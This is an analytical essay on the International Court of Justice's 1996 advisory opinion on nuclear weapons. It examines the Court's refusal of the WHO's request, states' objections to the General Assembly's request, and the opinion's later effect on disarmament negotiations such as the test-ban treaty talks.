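The Court addressed that complaint briefly in paragraph 16. It noted some states' objection that the Assembly had not explained the precise purpose of its request. It then wrote that it was not for the Court "to purport to decide" whether the Assembly needed an opinion to carry out its functions, and that the Assembly had the right to judge the usefulness of an opinion "in the light of its own needs".

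That was essentially Egypt's position. In this paragraph the Court did not discuss Britain's four categories or mention the test it had applied to the Western Sahara request, though Britain and France had both relied on that test. The Court left the question of the request's purpose to the Assembly, so it did not need to find one itself.

### The refusal of the WHO's request

The Court was much less deferential to the WHO. On the same day, it decided by eleven votes to three that it could not give the opinion the WHO had requested, according to the Court's summary of the case. Because it lacked jurisdiction, it did not consider whether to use its discretion to refuse the request.

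Article 96 of the UN Charter limits the opinions that specialised agencies can request. These agencies, such as the WHO, have their own members and constitution and work with the UN in a particular field. The International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) sets out three conditions for such a request. The General Assembly must have authorised the agency to ask for opinions, the question must be legal, and it must fall within the agency's field. The WHO met the first two conditions but not the third.

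The judges decided this by going through the WHO's functions, which its constitution lists under 22 headings. They accepted that the organisation could study the effects of nuclear weapons on health and take measures to protect people from them. But the WHO had asked whether using the weapons was lawful, and the Court could not see how the answer would affect the WHO's work. A nuclear explosion does the same harm to health, and doctors have to treat the victims, whether or not it is legal.

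The WHO had tried in its resolution to connect the legal question to health. It argued that no health service could cope with a nuclear war, so prevention was the only remedy, and that prevention required clarity about the law. The Court replied that the WHO could take only the preventive measures its constitution allowed. It pointed out that the WHO's own experts had said in a 1987 report that it was not for them to outline the political steps needed to remove the threat, and had recommended that the organisation spread information about the health effects of nuclear war.

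The Court based this on what it called the "principle of speciality". States have general powers, but an international organisation has only the powers its members gave it for particular purposes, and any others it needs to achieve them. Each agency in the UN system has its own field. The WHO's is public health, while the use of force, the regulation of armaments and disarmament belong to the UN itself. The Court reasoned that otherwise any agency could ask about the legality of a weapon merely by showing that the weapon's use might affect the agency's aims.

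Supporters of the WHO's request argued that its assembly had adopted the resolution by a proper majority, so the Court should presume it valid. The judges answered that a correct vote does not give an organisation a power it lacks. Each body first decides its own competence, but the Court must also satisfy itself that it has jurisdiction. The Court also rejected the argument that the General Assembly had made up for this lack of power by welcoming the WHO's request in resolution 49/75 K.

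None of this prevented the Assembly from asking. The Court turned down the WHO's request because disarmament was the UN's responsibility, and the Assembly is the UN body in which every member sits. In May 1993 the WHO's legal counsel had advised the organisation's members that the question was outside the WHO's normal competence but that the General Assembly could refer it to the Court. The United States and the United Kingdom both quoted this advice in their statements against the WHO's request in June 1994. Six months later both voted against a request from the General Assembly, and in 1995 they asked the Court not to answer it.

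The objecting states did not quite contradict themselves, because a body can have the right to ask a question without needing the answer. But the American argument was weaker against the General Assembly than it had been against the WHO. In 1994 the United States objected that the WHO's question concerned matters before "other bodies of the United Nations which have an express mandate" to deal with them. A year later it used almost the same sentence against the General Assembly, which was itself one of those bodies.

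The Government of the United States (1995) made a similar argument in its later comments on the WHO's request. Some states had claimed that treaties on the environment and human rights also prohibited nuclear weapons. The United States replied that an opinion on those treaties could not help the WHO, because other bodies, such as the UN Environment Programme and the UN's human rights commission, dealt with them. This is a good argument against a request from an agency with a narrow field, but not against one from the Assembly, whose field covers the whole Charter.

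### What is left of the discretion to refuse

Read literally, paragraph 16 means that the Court could never refuse a request from the Assembly on the ground that an opinion would be useless. That is hard to reconcile with the Western Sahara opinion, in which the Court checked for itself that an answer would have some practical effect. The Court did not say in 1996 that it was abandoning this check.

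The two opinions can be reconciled if the Court keeps the power to decline questions that later events have made moot. Suppose the Assembly asked whether a state met the conditions for UN membership, and the state withdrew its application before the Court replied. The judges could decline to answer without disputing the Assembly's view of its own needs, because the Assembly would no longer need the answer. Something close to this happened in the Northern Cameroons case, but it would rarely happen with a general question about the law.

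When it considered jurisdiction, the Court also confirmed that the question related to the Assembly's work. This test concerns the question's subject, not whether the Assembly needs the advice, and the Assembly's requests will nearly always pass it.

In the WHO case, the judges examined what the WHO did, asked whether knowing the law would make any difference to that work, and concluded that it would not. This was in substance a finding about usefulness, and it overrode the view of a majority of the WHO's voting members. The Court could treat the WHO and the General Assembly differently because the Charter limits what agencies may ask, but it cannot have thought that judges are unable to assess whether a UN body needs an answer.

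There is good reason to let the Assembly decide whether an opinion would be useful, because the judges would otherwise have to predict how 185 governments would use it, and even the effect of an old opinion is open to dispute. But France identified a drawback. A majority could ask the Court a question only to obtain support for its own policies, and the judges could not object as long as the question was a legal one and there was no other compelling reason to refuse.

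The Court could have avoided that drawback by applying its 1975 test. The Assembly debated nuclear weapons every year and had raised the idea of a treaty against their use as early as 1961, which is probably enough to show that an answer would have had a practical effect. The objection would still have failed, but the Court would have kept a modest check on requests with no real purpose. Under paragraph 16, a government raising the same objection to an Assembly request can argue little except that events have made the question pointless.

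## The objection that the question was political and asked the Court to make law

Those who complained that the General Assembly had no use for an opinion also suspected that the majority had another aim. France, Germany and the United States told the Court that the request was political, but they used the word in four senses.

| What was political | The argument | Who pressed it | What they wanted the Court to conclude |
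|---|---|---|---|
| The subject | Nuclear deterrence and defence policy are for governments to decide | France and Germany | It had no jurisdiction |
| The motive | The sponsors wanted backing for their own policies, not legal advice | France | It should use its discretion to refuse |
| The support | Too many states had opposed the request or abstained | The United States, with different versions from France and Germany | It should use its discretion to refuse |
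| The effect on the Court | An answer would damage the Court's standing | The United States, Germany and France | It should use its discretion to refuse |

France and Germany also argued that states had never settled whether using nuclear weapons was lawful, so the Court could answer only by making the law itself. This objection should be considered separately from the political one, although France used it to explain why the subject was political.

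### Deterrence as a subject for judges

Germany made the plainest argument that the subject was political in its *Statement by the Government of the Federal Republic of Germany* (1995), which called the question "basically a political one" that looked legal only at first glance. Germany reasoned that the main purpose of nuclear weapons, unlike other weapons, is to prevent wars rather than fight them. Their use in war had remained hypothetical for decades, and states and alliances had taken that into account in their security policies. Judges who assessed the use of nuclear weapons would therefore be assessing those policies, and the world would see any decision as an answer to a political question.

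The French government agreed that nobody could consider the weapons apart from their purpose of preventing war, and it credited deterrence with helping to avert another world war. It said judges had no business deciding what place deterrence should have in keeping the peace, or judging the strategic balance or any state's defence policy. France cited the Court's 1986 judgment on American military activities in Nicaragua, in which the Court said it should not make military assessments. But in the same judgment the Court ruled on self-defence and found that the United States had used force unlawfully, so it evidently thought it could do this without making military assessments.

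Both governments concluded that the Court had no power to answer. They relied on *Certain Expenses of the United Nations*, the 1962 opinion in which the Court stated that it must decline a question that is not legal. France nevertheless presented the argument as its first "compelling reason" for a refusal, a term used when the Court has the power to answer but may choose not to.

The United States did not agree with this. Its *Written Statement of Government of the United States of America* (1995) accepted that the Assembly could request an opinion on any legal question, and twice called this question a legal one. It raised politics only as a matter for the Court's discretion.

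In paragraph 13 of its opinion, the International Court of Justice replied that many questions in international life have political aspects, which do not stop them from being legal. The Court looked instead at whether answering the question was judicial work, which includes telling the Assembly whether something states might do is compatible with their legal obligations.

The Court cited *Certain Expenses* in support. In that case the Assembly had asked whether the cost of peacekeeping in the Middle East and the Congo counted as a UN expense, which all members have to share. The Court answered even though the Soviet Union, France and others were withholding money over the issue. It also quoted its 1980 opinion on an agreement between the WHO and Egypt, in which it had said that an organisation may particularly need legal advice when political considerations are prominent. Arab governments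 had wanted to move the WHO's regional office out of Alexandria after Egypt made peace with Israel. The Court advised on the duties to consult and to give reasonable notice, without addressing the political dispute.

France and Germany had tried to distinguish these precedents in advance. France quoted the 1948 opinion on admission to the UN, in which the Court had refused to treat a request as political because it asked the judges to interpret a treaty. Germany described the 1962 and 1980 opinions in the same way. The nuclear question did not mention a treaty. Their reading of the older cases is fair, and the Court extended those precedents in 1996 when it described its task as assessing conduct against international law in general.

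It had good reason to do so, because Article 38 of the Statute requires the Court to apply custom as well as treaties. Custom is the general practice that states follow because they believe the law requires it. A question about custom is no more political than a question about a treaty. France itself relied on Article 38 at the Court's hearing of 2 November 1995 to explain how to establish whether a customary rule exists.

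Germany also undermined its own argument by making a legal assessment of the threat on which deterrence depends. At the end of its statement, in case the Court decided to answer, it said that a threat to use nuclear weapons could be permissible only in self-defence. France explained at more length that a state may announce that it will use nuclear weapons if another state attacks it, but that a threat is illegal if its aim is one the UN Charter forbids. Both governments said this without having to decide whether deterrence keeps the peace, and the judges could do the same.

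### The motive and the votes

Campaigners started the request, and the Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory opinion of the international court of justice on nuclear weapons* (2026) credits the World Court Project. France argued that the sponsors wanted only one answer, that nuclear weapons were illegal in all circumstances, and cited the resolution's preamble as evidence. It also noted that Morocco, Germany and the United Kingdom had warned in the First Committee that a second request would look like an attempt to pressure the judges, who already had the WHO's question before them. In France's view, seeking support for a political position in this way misused the advisory procedure.

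Yet France conceded that, under the Court's case law, political motives alone were no reason to refuse. Egypt quoted the 1948 opinion, in which the Court had said it was not concerned with the motives behind a request. In paragraph 13 of its opinion on the 1994 request, the Court again called such motives irrelevant to its jurisdiction.

This is the right approach, because the sponsors could get the answer they wanted only if the judges agreed with them. Most people who consult a lawyer hope to hear that they are in the right. The sponsors also risked getting an authoritative opinion against them. France told the judges that if they did answer, they could only find that no general ban existed.

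The US government was more concerned about the governments that had not supported the request. In the final vote, 81 states opposed it or abstained, three more than voted for it, and the United States asked the Court to take this into account. But some of those states, such as Sweden, abstained because of the request's timing, so the total overstates opposition to the request itself.

Egypt answered that a resolution expresses the legally valid will of the Assembly if members adopt it by the majority the Charter requires, whatever the margin. The Charter requires a simple majority of those voting for or against on most decisions, and two-thirds on important questions, such as recommendations on peace and security. The request received 64 per cent, just short of two-thirds, but France, Germany and the United States did not argue that the higher threshold applied. They accepted that the resolution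 was valid but wanted the Court to give it less weight.

The Court declined to do that. In paragraph 16 it wrote that once the Assembly has adopted a request, the judges will not consider its origins, its political history or the distribution of votes when deciding whether there are compelling reasons to refuse it. The Court did not explain why, but there is a reason in Egypt's argument. The Charter sets how many votes a resolution needs, and if judges expected more, they would in effect change the Assembly's voting rules. Governments that had lost a vote in the Assembly could then get the Court to refuse the request by pointing out how many of them there were.

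The German government drew a different conclusion from years of Assembly votes on the legality of nuclear weapons. It saw majorities but no sign of consensus, and so no common *opinio juris*, the belief that the law requires or forbids something. Germany therefore thought that no legal answer could be valid for all states and that an opinion would hardly overcome their differences.

Egypt had answered the American complaint by quoting the Court's remark, in its 1971 opinion on Namibia, that states disagree about the law in practically every advisory case and would not need its advice if they agreed. That remark fits the German complaint better. The United States gave another answer when it argued, on the law itself, that custom could not prohibit nuclear weapons over the objections of the states that had them, so no customary ban existed. If that is correct, the lack of consensus settles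 the legal question clearly, though not as the sponsors hoped.

### The Court's own standing

The United States warned in one sentence that advice on what was "in many respects essentially a political matter" could undermine the Court's authority and effectiveness. Germany quoted the Court's 1963 judgment in the Northern Cameroons case, which said that the Court, not the parties, must guard its judicial integrity. Germany suggested that an opinion unable to settle the disagreement among states might affect how people saw that integrity. France feared that a ruling on deterrence would discredit the Court's judicial role.

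Georges Abi-Saab, a professor of international law who spoke for Egypt, addressed this objection at the hearing of 1 November 1995. According to the International Court of Justice's record, he summarized it as a claim that the request was "politically awkward" and put the Court in an awkward situation. He doubted that the judges were free to refuse for that reason. The idea that they had a choice came from the Covenant of the League of Nations. The English text provided that the Permanent Court "may" give an advisory opinion, while the equally official French text provided that it *will* give one (*donnera*). Abi-Saab thought the difference was smaller than it seemed, because even the English "may" only gave the Permanent Court the power to advise.

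The Court did not go that far. In paragraph 14 it called the "may" in its Statute "more than an enabling provision", so it still had to answer the American warning, but it never did so directly. In paragraph 13 it dismissed the political implications of an opinion, but only when deciding whether it had jurisdiction. The United States had raised them as a reason for the Court to use its discretion to decline the request. The Court's remarks in paragraph 16 on the history of the request and the votes do not cover the effect of an opinion on its own standing.

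The argument had some merit, because an advisory opinion has influence only if governments take it seriously, and four of the five nuclear-weapon states had voted against requesting this one. But refusing could also have damaged the Court. If its first discretionary refusal of a request had come at the urging of nuclear-armed states, the 78 governments that had voted for the request could reasonably have called that political too. The judges had no reliable way to tell whether answering or refusing would hurt the Court more. They could best protect its reputation by giving an answer based on law, if there was law to base it on.

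### France's case that the Court would be making law

France told the Court that states had deliberately avoided the question of whether using nuclear weapons was lawful, even in negotiations where they could have raised it. It argued that the General Assembly was asking the judges for a general rule, and that giving one would make the Court a legislator.

Germany explained why governments had dealt with particular nuclear dangers by treaty instead of negotiating a general ban. Various states had long demanded a ban, but it had never been on the agenda of any negotiating forum. Governments knew they could not agree on one, and they feared that a quarrel over an unachievable goal would block more modest progress. Germany's main example of such a treaty was the NPT, which by then had 178 members. It accepts that five states have nuclear weapons and commits them to negotiate on disarmament.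 Germany argued that the Court had to respect states' right to make law in this way.

The two governments made different claims. France's reference to a legislator implied that the law had a gap the Court would have to fill. Germany's account implied that judges should leave the matter alone even if existing rules could settle it, because states had decided to proceed by treaty.

The claim about a gap conflicts with the *Lotus* principle, on which France also relied. Under that principle, states may do whatever no rule forbids, so there cannot be a gap. A court that finds no rule against a particular use of nuclear weapons can conclude that the use is lawful.

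At the hearing of 2 November, Marc Perrin de Brichambaut, the director of legal affairs at the French foreign ministry, told the International Court of Justice that it could only find that no customary rule prohibited the use of nuclear weapons. The treaties, he said, showed that international law accepted their possible use. He also explained how to reach this conclusion, and the method he described was ordinary judicial work. He said the judges should examine what states actually do and what they believe the law requires, giving particular attention to the states most closely concerned.

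On France's theory, then, the Court would be making law only if it announced a ban that did not exist. That is a good reason for judges to be careful before announcing one, but they would have to consider the question to find out whether a ban existed, and therefore whether the objection was correct.

The objection is stronger without the *Lotus* principle, which holds that states are free to do what no rule forbids. Without that principle, the absence of a ban leaves the matter open, and a judge who declared the weapons lawful or unlawful might be making law rather than applying it. The Court's president, Bedjaoui (1996), wrote in *Declaration of President Bedjaoui* that the *Lotus* decision should have very limited application to the nuclear question. But France could hardly have made the stronger form of the objection, because it needed *Lotus* to defend its weapons.

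Egypt denied that there was a gap in the law, which it thought already prohibited nuclear weapons. It argued that the Assembly's resolutions stated existing law in precise legal language, and that a long series of them with consistent support could even create a customary rule. Britain and the United States objected that the resolutions were not binding and that states directly affected had not accepted them.

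France's fear had some basis here. If the Court had held that a majority's repeated resolutions were binding on states that had always rejected them, the judges would have given the majority a law it could not pass itself. But whether resolutions can bind dissenting states is also a question about existing law, and the judges were free to decide it against Egypt.

### What paragraph 18 assumes

In paragraph 18 the International Court of Justice agreed that it "cannot legislate" and said that the request did not require it to. Its task was to determine whether any rules applied to the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The Court did not accept the objection's premise that the existing law was "devoid of relevant rules". It added that when judges state the law, they must specify its scope and sometimes note its general trend.

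This reply itself assumes that general rules apply to a weapon even if no treaty bans it outright. The United States offered some evidence to the contrary in its written statement. It pointed out that states had prohibited the use of several other weapons by treaty or declaration: exploding bullets in 1868, chemical and biological weapons in 1925, techniques for modifying the environment in 1977, and weapons with undetectable fragments in 1981. It argued that states would have put any general prohibition on nuclear weapons in a similar agreement.

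That is a reasonable argument against an outright ban, but it does not show that nuclear weapons are exempt from the rules that apply to every weapon. The United States did not claim that they were. It went through the law of armed conflict under twelve headings, from attacks on civilians to genocide, which suggests it accepted that there was relevant law.

The Court gave a better reason for its assumption later in the opinion, in a passage that appears in the Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy's *The French “Interpretative Declaration” Regarding Nuclear Weapons*. The Court said that the principles of humanitarian law are humanitarian by nature and therefore apply "to all forms of warfare and to all kinds of weapons", including future ones. A rule against attacking civilians exists to protect them, and they need that protection just as much from a weapon invented after states accepted the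 rule. If the law of war covered only existing weapons, a state could escape it by building a new one.

The Court noted in paragraph 22 that the nuclear-armed states appearing before it did not dispute this. Their position defeats the claim that there was no law to apply. It also answers much of Germany's argument about the choices states had made. Although states had chosen not to negotiate a general ban, they had not exempted nuclear weapons from the existing rules on civilians and unnecessary suffering.

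Their concession does not fully answer the objection, because governments can agree that a rule applies and still disagree about what it forbids. A judge can condemn a nuclear attack aimed at a city's residents by applying the rule on civilians almost as it stands. To conclude from the same rule that every nuclear strike is unlawful, even one on a warship far from land, the judge has to add a good deal about what such weapons always do. At some point the judge stops applying the old rule and starts making a new one, and the Court did not explain in paragraph 18 how to recognise that point.

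The Court's remark about noting the "general trend" of the law makes it harder to tell stating the law from making it. Since 1959 states had concluded treaties that restricted where they could test, station or use nuclear weapons. Egypt took these as evidence that a comprehensive prohibition was emerging, while the United States thought they would have been unnecessary if a prohibition existed. A court can properly report that the law is moving towards a ban, but it would be legislating if it told states that they already had to obey one.

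Shahabuddeen raised the hardest case, in which a state cannot defend itself without endangering the survival of the human species. He wrote that the need for self-defense is imperative and the need to avoid that danger no less so, and he asked which should give way and whether that is a question of law at all. He had nevertheless voted to answer the Assembly's request. If no existing rule decided between the two needs, judges who chose one would be making law, as France feared, but they could still report that they had found no such rule.

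## The objection that an opinion would harm disarmament talks

All six objecting states also warned the Court in 1995 that even a sound legal answer could do damage, because it would come during several disarmament negotiations. Unlike their other objections, which were about law and the Court's proper role, this one was a set of predictions that can now be compared with what happened.

### The talks under way in 1995

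The UK government described the negotiations in its statement of June 1995. The latest success was the conference in New York on the NPT. Most of the treaty's members have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and its Article VI contains the duty to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. It had come into force in 1970, and after 25 years its members had to decide how long it should continue. All but three of them attended, and on 11 May 1995 they extended it indefinitely without a vote. On the same day they agreed on further work:

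- The Conference on Disarmament was to finish the CTBT no later than 1996.
- Governments were to start negotiating at once on a ban on producing fissile material for weapons, meaning the plutonium and highly enriched uranium that explode in them.
- The nuclear-weapon states were to make "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce their arsenals, with the ultimate goal of eliminating them.

The main effort to reduce nuclear arsenals was START II, a treaty the United States and Russia had signed in 1993 to cut their long-range weapons. Both had promised to seek ratification during 1995, and their presidents had asked experts to discuss deeper cuts after that. The NPT's members also wanted stronger guarantees for states without nuclear weapons, perhaps in a binding treaty, and planned to review progress in 2000.

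Britain thought these talks had succeeded because states concentrated on the points where their interests coincided and set aside their wide disagreements about the usefulness and even the morality of nuclear weapons. The United States likewise said that states had put aside their differences over the law and agreed on practical measures. The objection depends on this account. If the talks worked because nobody pressed the question of legality, a ruling either way could upset them.

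### How an opinion might do harm

Britain described three possible kinds of harm:

- If the Court held that nuclear weapons could never be lawful, some states might leave agreements that fell short of complete disarmament, or stop negotiating new ones.
- If the Court held that using them could sometimes be lawful, states outside the existing treaties would have less reason to renounce them.
- Whatever the Court held, negotiators might start debating its opinion instead of the complex details in front of them.

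Britain did not say which states would leave after a finding of illegality. It may have meant those with nuclear weapons, which might not want to bargain with governments that regarded their arsenals as unlawful. But the wording fits opponents of nuclear weapons at least as well. Neither the NPT nor a test ban would eliminate existing weapons at once, and once the Court had called those weapons illegal, a government might refuse to sign treaties that seemed to tolerate them.

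The United States predicted a "fruitless debate about the legal implications of the Court's pronouncements". Unlike Britain, it also said that if the opinion affected treaties on the environment or human rights, governments could find it harder to cooperate in those fields too.

The sponsors withdrew their first draft in 1993, and the French government treated this as an admission that a request could do harm. The admission deserves some weight because it came from supporters of a request. But the sponsors were judging the situation before the CTBT negotiations had opened, and by the summer of 1994 they had changed their minds.

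France also cited warnings from delegates in the Assembly's debates that a ruling might harden positions, weaken confidence in treaties that states relied on for their security, and distract attention from the build-up of conventional arms and from secret weapons programmes. But Britain, France and the United States gave no example in their written statements of a court ruling that had disrupted arms negotiations.

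The events of 1995 also count against the objection. Both requests were already before the Court when the NPT's members extended the treaty. In August 1995 the United States and France accepted that the CTBT should ban nuclear explosions of any size, which removed one of the largest obstacles to that treaty. The prospect of a ruling evidently did not stop governments from reaching agreements, though a pending case is less disruptive than a ruling.

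### Useless and dangerous at once

Egypt called the predictions "pure conjecture". It saw no reason why governments could not negotiate after an authoritative statement of the law. It thought that confirming nuclear weapons were illegal would end a long debate and probably help states carry out Article VI.

Egypt was guessing too. It considered only the answer it wanted and did not reply to Britain's warning about a finding that using nuclear weapons could sometimes be lawful. It also assumed that a non-binding opinion would stop governments on the losing side from arguing.

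Egypt made the better point that two of the objectors' claims were hard to reconcile. In Egypt's summary, they said that an opinion could have no useful legal effect or, "alternatively, and paradoxically", that it would definitely harm the negotiations.

The claim that an opinion would harm disarmament talks is consistent with the claim that it would bind no one and help no one. A leaked memorandum can wreck a negotiation without doing either. France made this distinction when it said that an opinion could have no direct legal or practical consequences, but that it would still matter if the Court took a position on such a political question. Governments might react to the Court's prestige even though they had no duty to follow its opinion.

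Political influence can help as well as harm, but France said that an opinion could only harm negotiations, whatever the Court's answer. The British and American account of the talks suggests why. If progress depended on silence about legality, any ruling would threaten that progress.

That makes the position consistent, but it weakens the claim that an opinion would be useless. Governments will change their policies because of an opinion, or quarrel over it, only if they take it seriously. If a ruling could weaken a state's reasons for renouncing nuclear weapons, the opposite ruling could strengthen them, and the Assembly would have gained something by asking. The objectors could reasonably argue that the harm would outweigh the benefit, but it was much harder to argue that an opinion influential enough to do harm could do no good.

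### Paragraph 17 of the opinion

The International Court of Justice accepted in paragraph 17 of its opinion that its conclusions would be relevant to the Assembly's debates and would add a new element to the negotiations. Beyond that, it said, the effect was "a matter of appreciation", meaning that people could reasonably judge it differently. The Court had heard opposite views and saw "no evident criteria" for preferring one, so it could not regard the possible harm as a compelling reason to refuse the request.

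The Court starts from the principle that it should reply to a request, so the states that wanted a refusal had to supply compelling reasons. Two equally plausible forecasts were not enough. If the Assembly had instead been required to show that an opinion would be safe, the same uncertainty would have led to a refusal.

Judges sometimes have to predict consequences. A court deciding whether to stop a factory from opening may have to estimate the harm to the neighbours, but it can hear evidence about the factory. In 1995 the judges had little except governments' assertions about how other governments would react to an opinion the court had not yet written, so they were right not to choose between those assertions by instinct.

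Still, the Court could have examined the forecasts more closely. In this paragraph of its opinion, it did not discuss Britain's three kinds of harm, the sponsors' withdrawal in 1993 or the agreements that states had reached while the requests were pending. It also did not rule out that harm to negotiations could justify a refusal. A government with better evidence could still use the argument, and several governments later used it over talks in the Middle East.

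### The test-ban treaty

The Court held that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would generally be contrary to international law, but could not decide whether this was so in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. Britain had imagined a clear answer, either that nuclear weapons were always unlawful or that states could sometimes use them. Later events therefore show only how governments reacted to a mixed answer, not what would have followed either of the clear ones.

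The CTBT negotiations are the best test, because the opinion came out during a break in them, so one can compare the delegates' positions before and after it. Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the negotiations, issued a revised draft on 28 June 1996, the last day of a session. The Court gave its opinion on 8 July, and the delegates met again on 29 July.

Disarmament Diplomacy's *Issue No. 7, July* (1996), part of a monthly digest of arms-control news, describes the weeks that followed in detail. Four of the five nuclear-weapon states already supported the draft treaty. China announced that it would stop testing, and agreed with the United States on how many votes the treaty's executive council would need to approve an inspection. On 22 August all five said they were willing to sign, and warned other governments against amending the text. No nuclear-weapon state left the talks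 because the Court had questioned the legality of its arsenal.

India did block the treaty at the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus. Its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, explained why on 20 August, according to the United Nations' *Many Countries, Despite Concerns, Could Accept Draft Test-Ban Treaty, Disarmament Conference Told* (1996). She said the draft did not commit the nuclear-weapon states to eliminating their weapons within a reasonable period. It also banned only explosions, she said, so states with advanced technology could go on improving their weapons through computer simulation and other laboratory work. She also objected that the draft put pressure on India to join a treaty India had rejected. As Inter Press Service explained, the treaty could take effect only after 44 named states, including India, had ratified it.

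India had long called for the elimination of nuclear weapons, and it was already linking the test-ban treaty to complete disarmament before the Court found those weapons generally unlawful. Six weeks after the ruling, it was rejecting this partial measure because the treaty lacked that link. The rejection is therefore not clear evidence of the harm that Britain had predicted. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, reported that India tabled three working papers in the first week of the 1996 session, linking the treaty to a timetable for disarmament. The United Nations' *Disarmament Conference Hears Further Calls for Rapid Conclusion of Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* (1996) dates Ghose's speech that week to January, more than five months before the opinion.

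India had also refused to support the draft before the opinion. Ghose said other governments changed the terms for the treaty's entry into force after India decided not to back Ramaker's May version. The terms she objected to were already in the draft of 28 June, so India must have decided by then. On 15 July, a week after the opinion, the Indian government repeated its complaints in a statement to the Parliament of India (1996). It regretted that the treaty was not part of a wider plan for nuclear disarmament and said the treaty should leave no loopholes for weapons laboratories.

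Stephen Ledogar, the American ambassador, called India "insincere" and said it only wanted to keep its nuclear option (RFE/RL 1996). If he was right, there is no more reason to blame the opinion than if India's stated motive was sincere.

Other governments hardly mentioned the Court. Disarmament Diplomacy summarized 18 national or joint statements attached to the negotiating committee's report, and the opinion does not appear in any of the summaries. The delegates argued about inspections, the treaty's costs, its weak language on disarmament and the seats on its executive council. This gives little support to the prediction that an opinion would sidetrack the talks.

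A few governments did cite the Court, but they still supported the CTBT, a partial measure that left existing weapons in place. On 8 August Nelson Mandela and New Zealand's prime minister, James Bolger, signed a joint memorandum that referred to the opinion and called for early signature of the treaty. South Africa's ambassador read it out, then declined to co-sponsor a plan by 28 non-aligned states to eliminate nuclear weapons by 2020. He thought its demand for simultaneous negotiations on several measures would probably block progress on all of them. Chile listed the opinion among contributions to the disarmament debate and also spoke in favour of the treaty.

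After India's veto, Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. The next day Indian diplomats said they wanted a comprehensive treaty but did not think this text was a sufficient step, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference Sponsored by India* (1996). The five nuclear-weapon states signed the treaty on 24 September. It has not entered into force, because several of the 44 named states have not ratified it. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999, after a debate mainly about whether other states could cheat and whether American weapons would stay reliable without tests.

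### The NPT, fissile material and START II

Britain also feared that states outside the existing treaties would feel freer to keep or acquire nuclear weapons if the Court found that using them could be lawful. The Court left that possibility open for extreme cases of self-defence, but membership of the NPT continued to grow, from 178 states in mid-1995 to 187 by the 2000 review conference, when only Cuba, India, Israel and Pakistan remained outside. The new members included Brazil, which had run a secret nuclear programme under military rule.

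At that conference the nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, in a final document that the members adopted by consensus. A group of non-nuclear states called the New Agenda Coalition had cited the Court's opinion in its campaign for this undertaking. That is some evidence that the opinion helped, though the coalition had many other arguments, including the promises of 1995.

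The worst setback came in May 1998, when India and then Pakistan tested nuclear weapons. Britain had worried about this kind of behaviour, but the two governments gave reasons other than the Court's opinion. India's prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, wrote to President Clinton about the threats from China and Pakistan. Pakistan had told the Conference on Disarmament in August 1996 that it would match any nuclear escalation by India. Both would probably have tested even if the Court had refused the Assembly's request.

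The talks on fissile material did fail. In June 1995 Britain expected them to begin soon, but by August 1996, according to Disarmament Diplomacy, governments were still deadlocked over whether a ban should cover existing stocks. India wanted to leave those stocks out and to link the ban to a wider commitment on disarmament. The United States and Britain wanted to start on the ban but opposed the committee on nuclear disarmament that most non-aligned states sought. The Conference set up a negotiating committee in 1998, but it lasted only a few weeks and produced no treaty. Pakistan later blocked negotiations because a ban on new production alone would leave India with a larger stock than Pakistan's.

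Governments did spend these talks arguing about general aims instead of the details of a treaty, much as Britain and the United States had predicted. But they were arguing about stocks and timetables, on which they had disagreed before the Court ruled. The opinion may have given the non-aligned states another argument for a disarmament committee, but they had already been demanding one against American and British opposition.

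START II had missed its target date before the Court gave its opinion. The US Senate approved it in January 1996. Russia's parliament delayed its approval until April 2000, largely because of NATO's expansion and American plans for missile defence, and the treaty never took effect.

### The yearly argument over what the Court meant

As the United States had predicted, the opinion was debated in the Assembly. The judges had found unanimously that states must pursue nuclear disarmament negotiations in good faith and bring them to a conclusion. Each year from the autumn of 1996, Malaysia sponsored a resolution that welcomed this finding and called for negotiations on a treaty to abolish nuclear weapons. The Assembly adopted it by large majorities, though most of the nuclear-weapon states opposed it.

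The United States set out its case against the resolution in *United States of America EOV*, an explanation of vote that appears to date from 1997. It said that the sponsors had misrepresented the opinion and were trying to turn advice into a "legal edict" that required immediate negotiations among many states, when it thought that talks with Russia were the only realistic approach. It also accused the sponsors of quoting Article VI selectively, leaving out the words about general and complete disarmament and so making it look as if states without nuclear weapons had no duties of their own.

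The United States did not think the opinion had changed its obligations. It said that a duty to negotiate in good faith already includes a duty to seek a successful conclusion. That is a fair reading of good faith, but it leaves open whether a state can satisfy the duty by trying sincerely and failing. Supporters of abolition thought the Court had asked for more. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament campaign, says in its factsheet *International Court of Justice and its 1996 advisory opinion* that states with nuclear weapons "are obligated to bring to a conclusion negotiations" on disarmament.

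Britain also concluded that it could keep its policy. In its 2006 white paper on renewing its nuclear deterrent, it noted that the Court had rejected the argument that using nuclear weapons would necessarily be unlawful. These responses count against the predictions on both sides. Governments that saw no need to change their policies had no reason to leave negotiations because of the opinion. But they also kept disputing what the law required, so Egypt was wrong to expect a ruling to end the debate.

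There is little sign that the debate obstructed anything, though whether it was fruitless is a matter of opinion. It took place mostly in the Assembly, which does not draft arms treaties, and was a small part of each autumn's disarmament business. The American explanation also undermines the idea that the Court had started the quarrel. In it, the United States said that the resolution was "not really about the ICJ's advisory opinion at all" and that it repeated demands states had already made in other resolutions.

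Better evidence that the opinion divided states came in July 2017, when 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Its preamble repeats the Court's finding on the duty to negotiate almost word for word. The nuclear-armed states boycotted the negotiations. Britain, France and the United States said they would never join, and complained that the treaty would deepen divisions and risked undermining existing security arrangements. They had feared something like this in 1995, and now states that considered the weapons unacceptable had adopted a complete ban without them. But those states stayed in the NPT. They had also waited two decades for the nuclear-weapon states to keep their promises, which probably did more than the Court's opinion to exhaust their patience.

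### Blame, credit and the missing comparison

In August 1996 many officials blamed other countries for the trouble over the CTBT. Ledogar and Pakistan's ambassador blamed India. Ghose blamed a small number of states that wanted to impose obligations on her country, and Iran's ambassador complained that others had cut the negotiations short. In the speeches that Disarmament Diplomacy summarized, none of them blamed the Court. The objecting governments had warned a year earlier that an opinion could harm disarmament talks, so they would have had good reason to say so if they had thought it was happening.

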